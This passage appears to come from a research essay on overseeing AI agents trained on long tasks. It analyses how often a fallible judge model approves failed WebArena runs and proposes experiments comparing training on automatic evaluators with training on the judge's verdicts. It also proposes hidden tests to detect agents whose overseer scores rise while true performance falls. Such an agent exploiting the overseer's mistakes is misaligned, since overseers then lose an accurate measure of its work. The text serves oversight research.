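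Shen and colleagues come closest to testing a limited overseer. They used a 27-billion-parameter model to judge each run's success from its actions and screenshots. This kind of judge agreed with WebArena's own evaluator 88.9% of the time. They used that evaluator for the final WebArena scores, so the 7.8-point improvement over the untrained model cannot have come merely from exploiting the judge's errors.

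However, an accuracy of 88.9% can be worse than it sounds when most runs fail. Suppose the judge is wrong equally often about successes and failures. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs, the share of accepted runs that are really failures is

$$\frac{0.111\,(1-p)}{0.111\,(1-p) + 0.889\,p}.$$

When the agent's success rate is 60%, 8% of the recordings the judge accepts are actually failures. That share rises to 36% at a success rate of 18%, roughly where the untrained model started on WebArena. At 5%, it reaches 70%, and the agent would mostly be learning to imitate failures.

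The success rate is likely to fall whenever developers lengthen the segments, so mistaken approvals would be most common at the start of each round. The judge will probably also make more mistakes on longer runs. Small increases in length keep the success rate higher, which helps both the agent and a fallible judge. The expert reviews before each increase should therefore cover enough approved runs, perhaps a few dozen, to estimate the share approved by mistake.

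### An experiment that would test both

An experiment could separate learning from oversight by training some agents on an automatic check and others on an overseer's verdicts, then scoring all of them with the check. WebArena would be a cheap place to start because all its tasks have evaluators. The researchers could set aside half of the 812 tasks for testing and train four kinds of agent on the rest:

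| | Trained on the evaluator | Trained on a model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10 actions | A | B |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 | C | D |

The difference between A and C would show whether the agent learns from longer runs when the score is right. Comparing C with D would show how much the overseer's mistakes cost at the longer length, and comparing A with B would show how much they cost at the shorter one. At each length, the researchers could calculate the share of the possible improvement that the overseer delivered:

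$$\frac{\text{score with overseer} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with evaluator} - \text{score before training}}.$$

Suppose the model scores 18% before training, A scores 24%, B 23%, C 30% and D 24%. With the overseer, B's gain is then 83% of A's at the short limit, but D's is only 50% of C's at the long one. The agent could learn from longer runs, but not when trained with this overseer. If C were no better than A, the longer runs would not help test the overseer, and the researchers would need tasks on which extra length helps. Each kind of agent would have to be trained several times, since differences of a few points on 400 tasks could easily be due to chance.

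A fifth kind of agent would test the central idea of the loop. It would train like D, except that the judge could question the agent from the previous round and search its recordings. If that raised D's 24% to 28%, the share delivered at the long limit would rise from 50% to 83%. D's judge should get the same amount of computation, but no access to the earlier agent or its recordings, because thinking for longer might help as much.

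Website tasks rarely contain mistakes that surface much later, so a second version should use software jobs like the one with the missing time zone. The researchers would write tests for faults that appear only hours after the action that causes them, and hide the results from the agent and the overseer until training was over. They would lengthen the segments from one hour to two, four and eight, and fit a new value estimate each time. After every round, they would compare the overseer's scores with the hidden test results. If the scores kept rising while the test results fell, the researchers could go back to the last round in which both had improved and look at what the agent had learned since.
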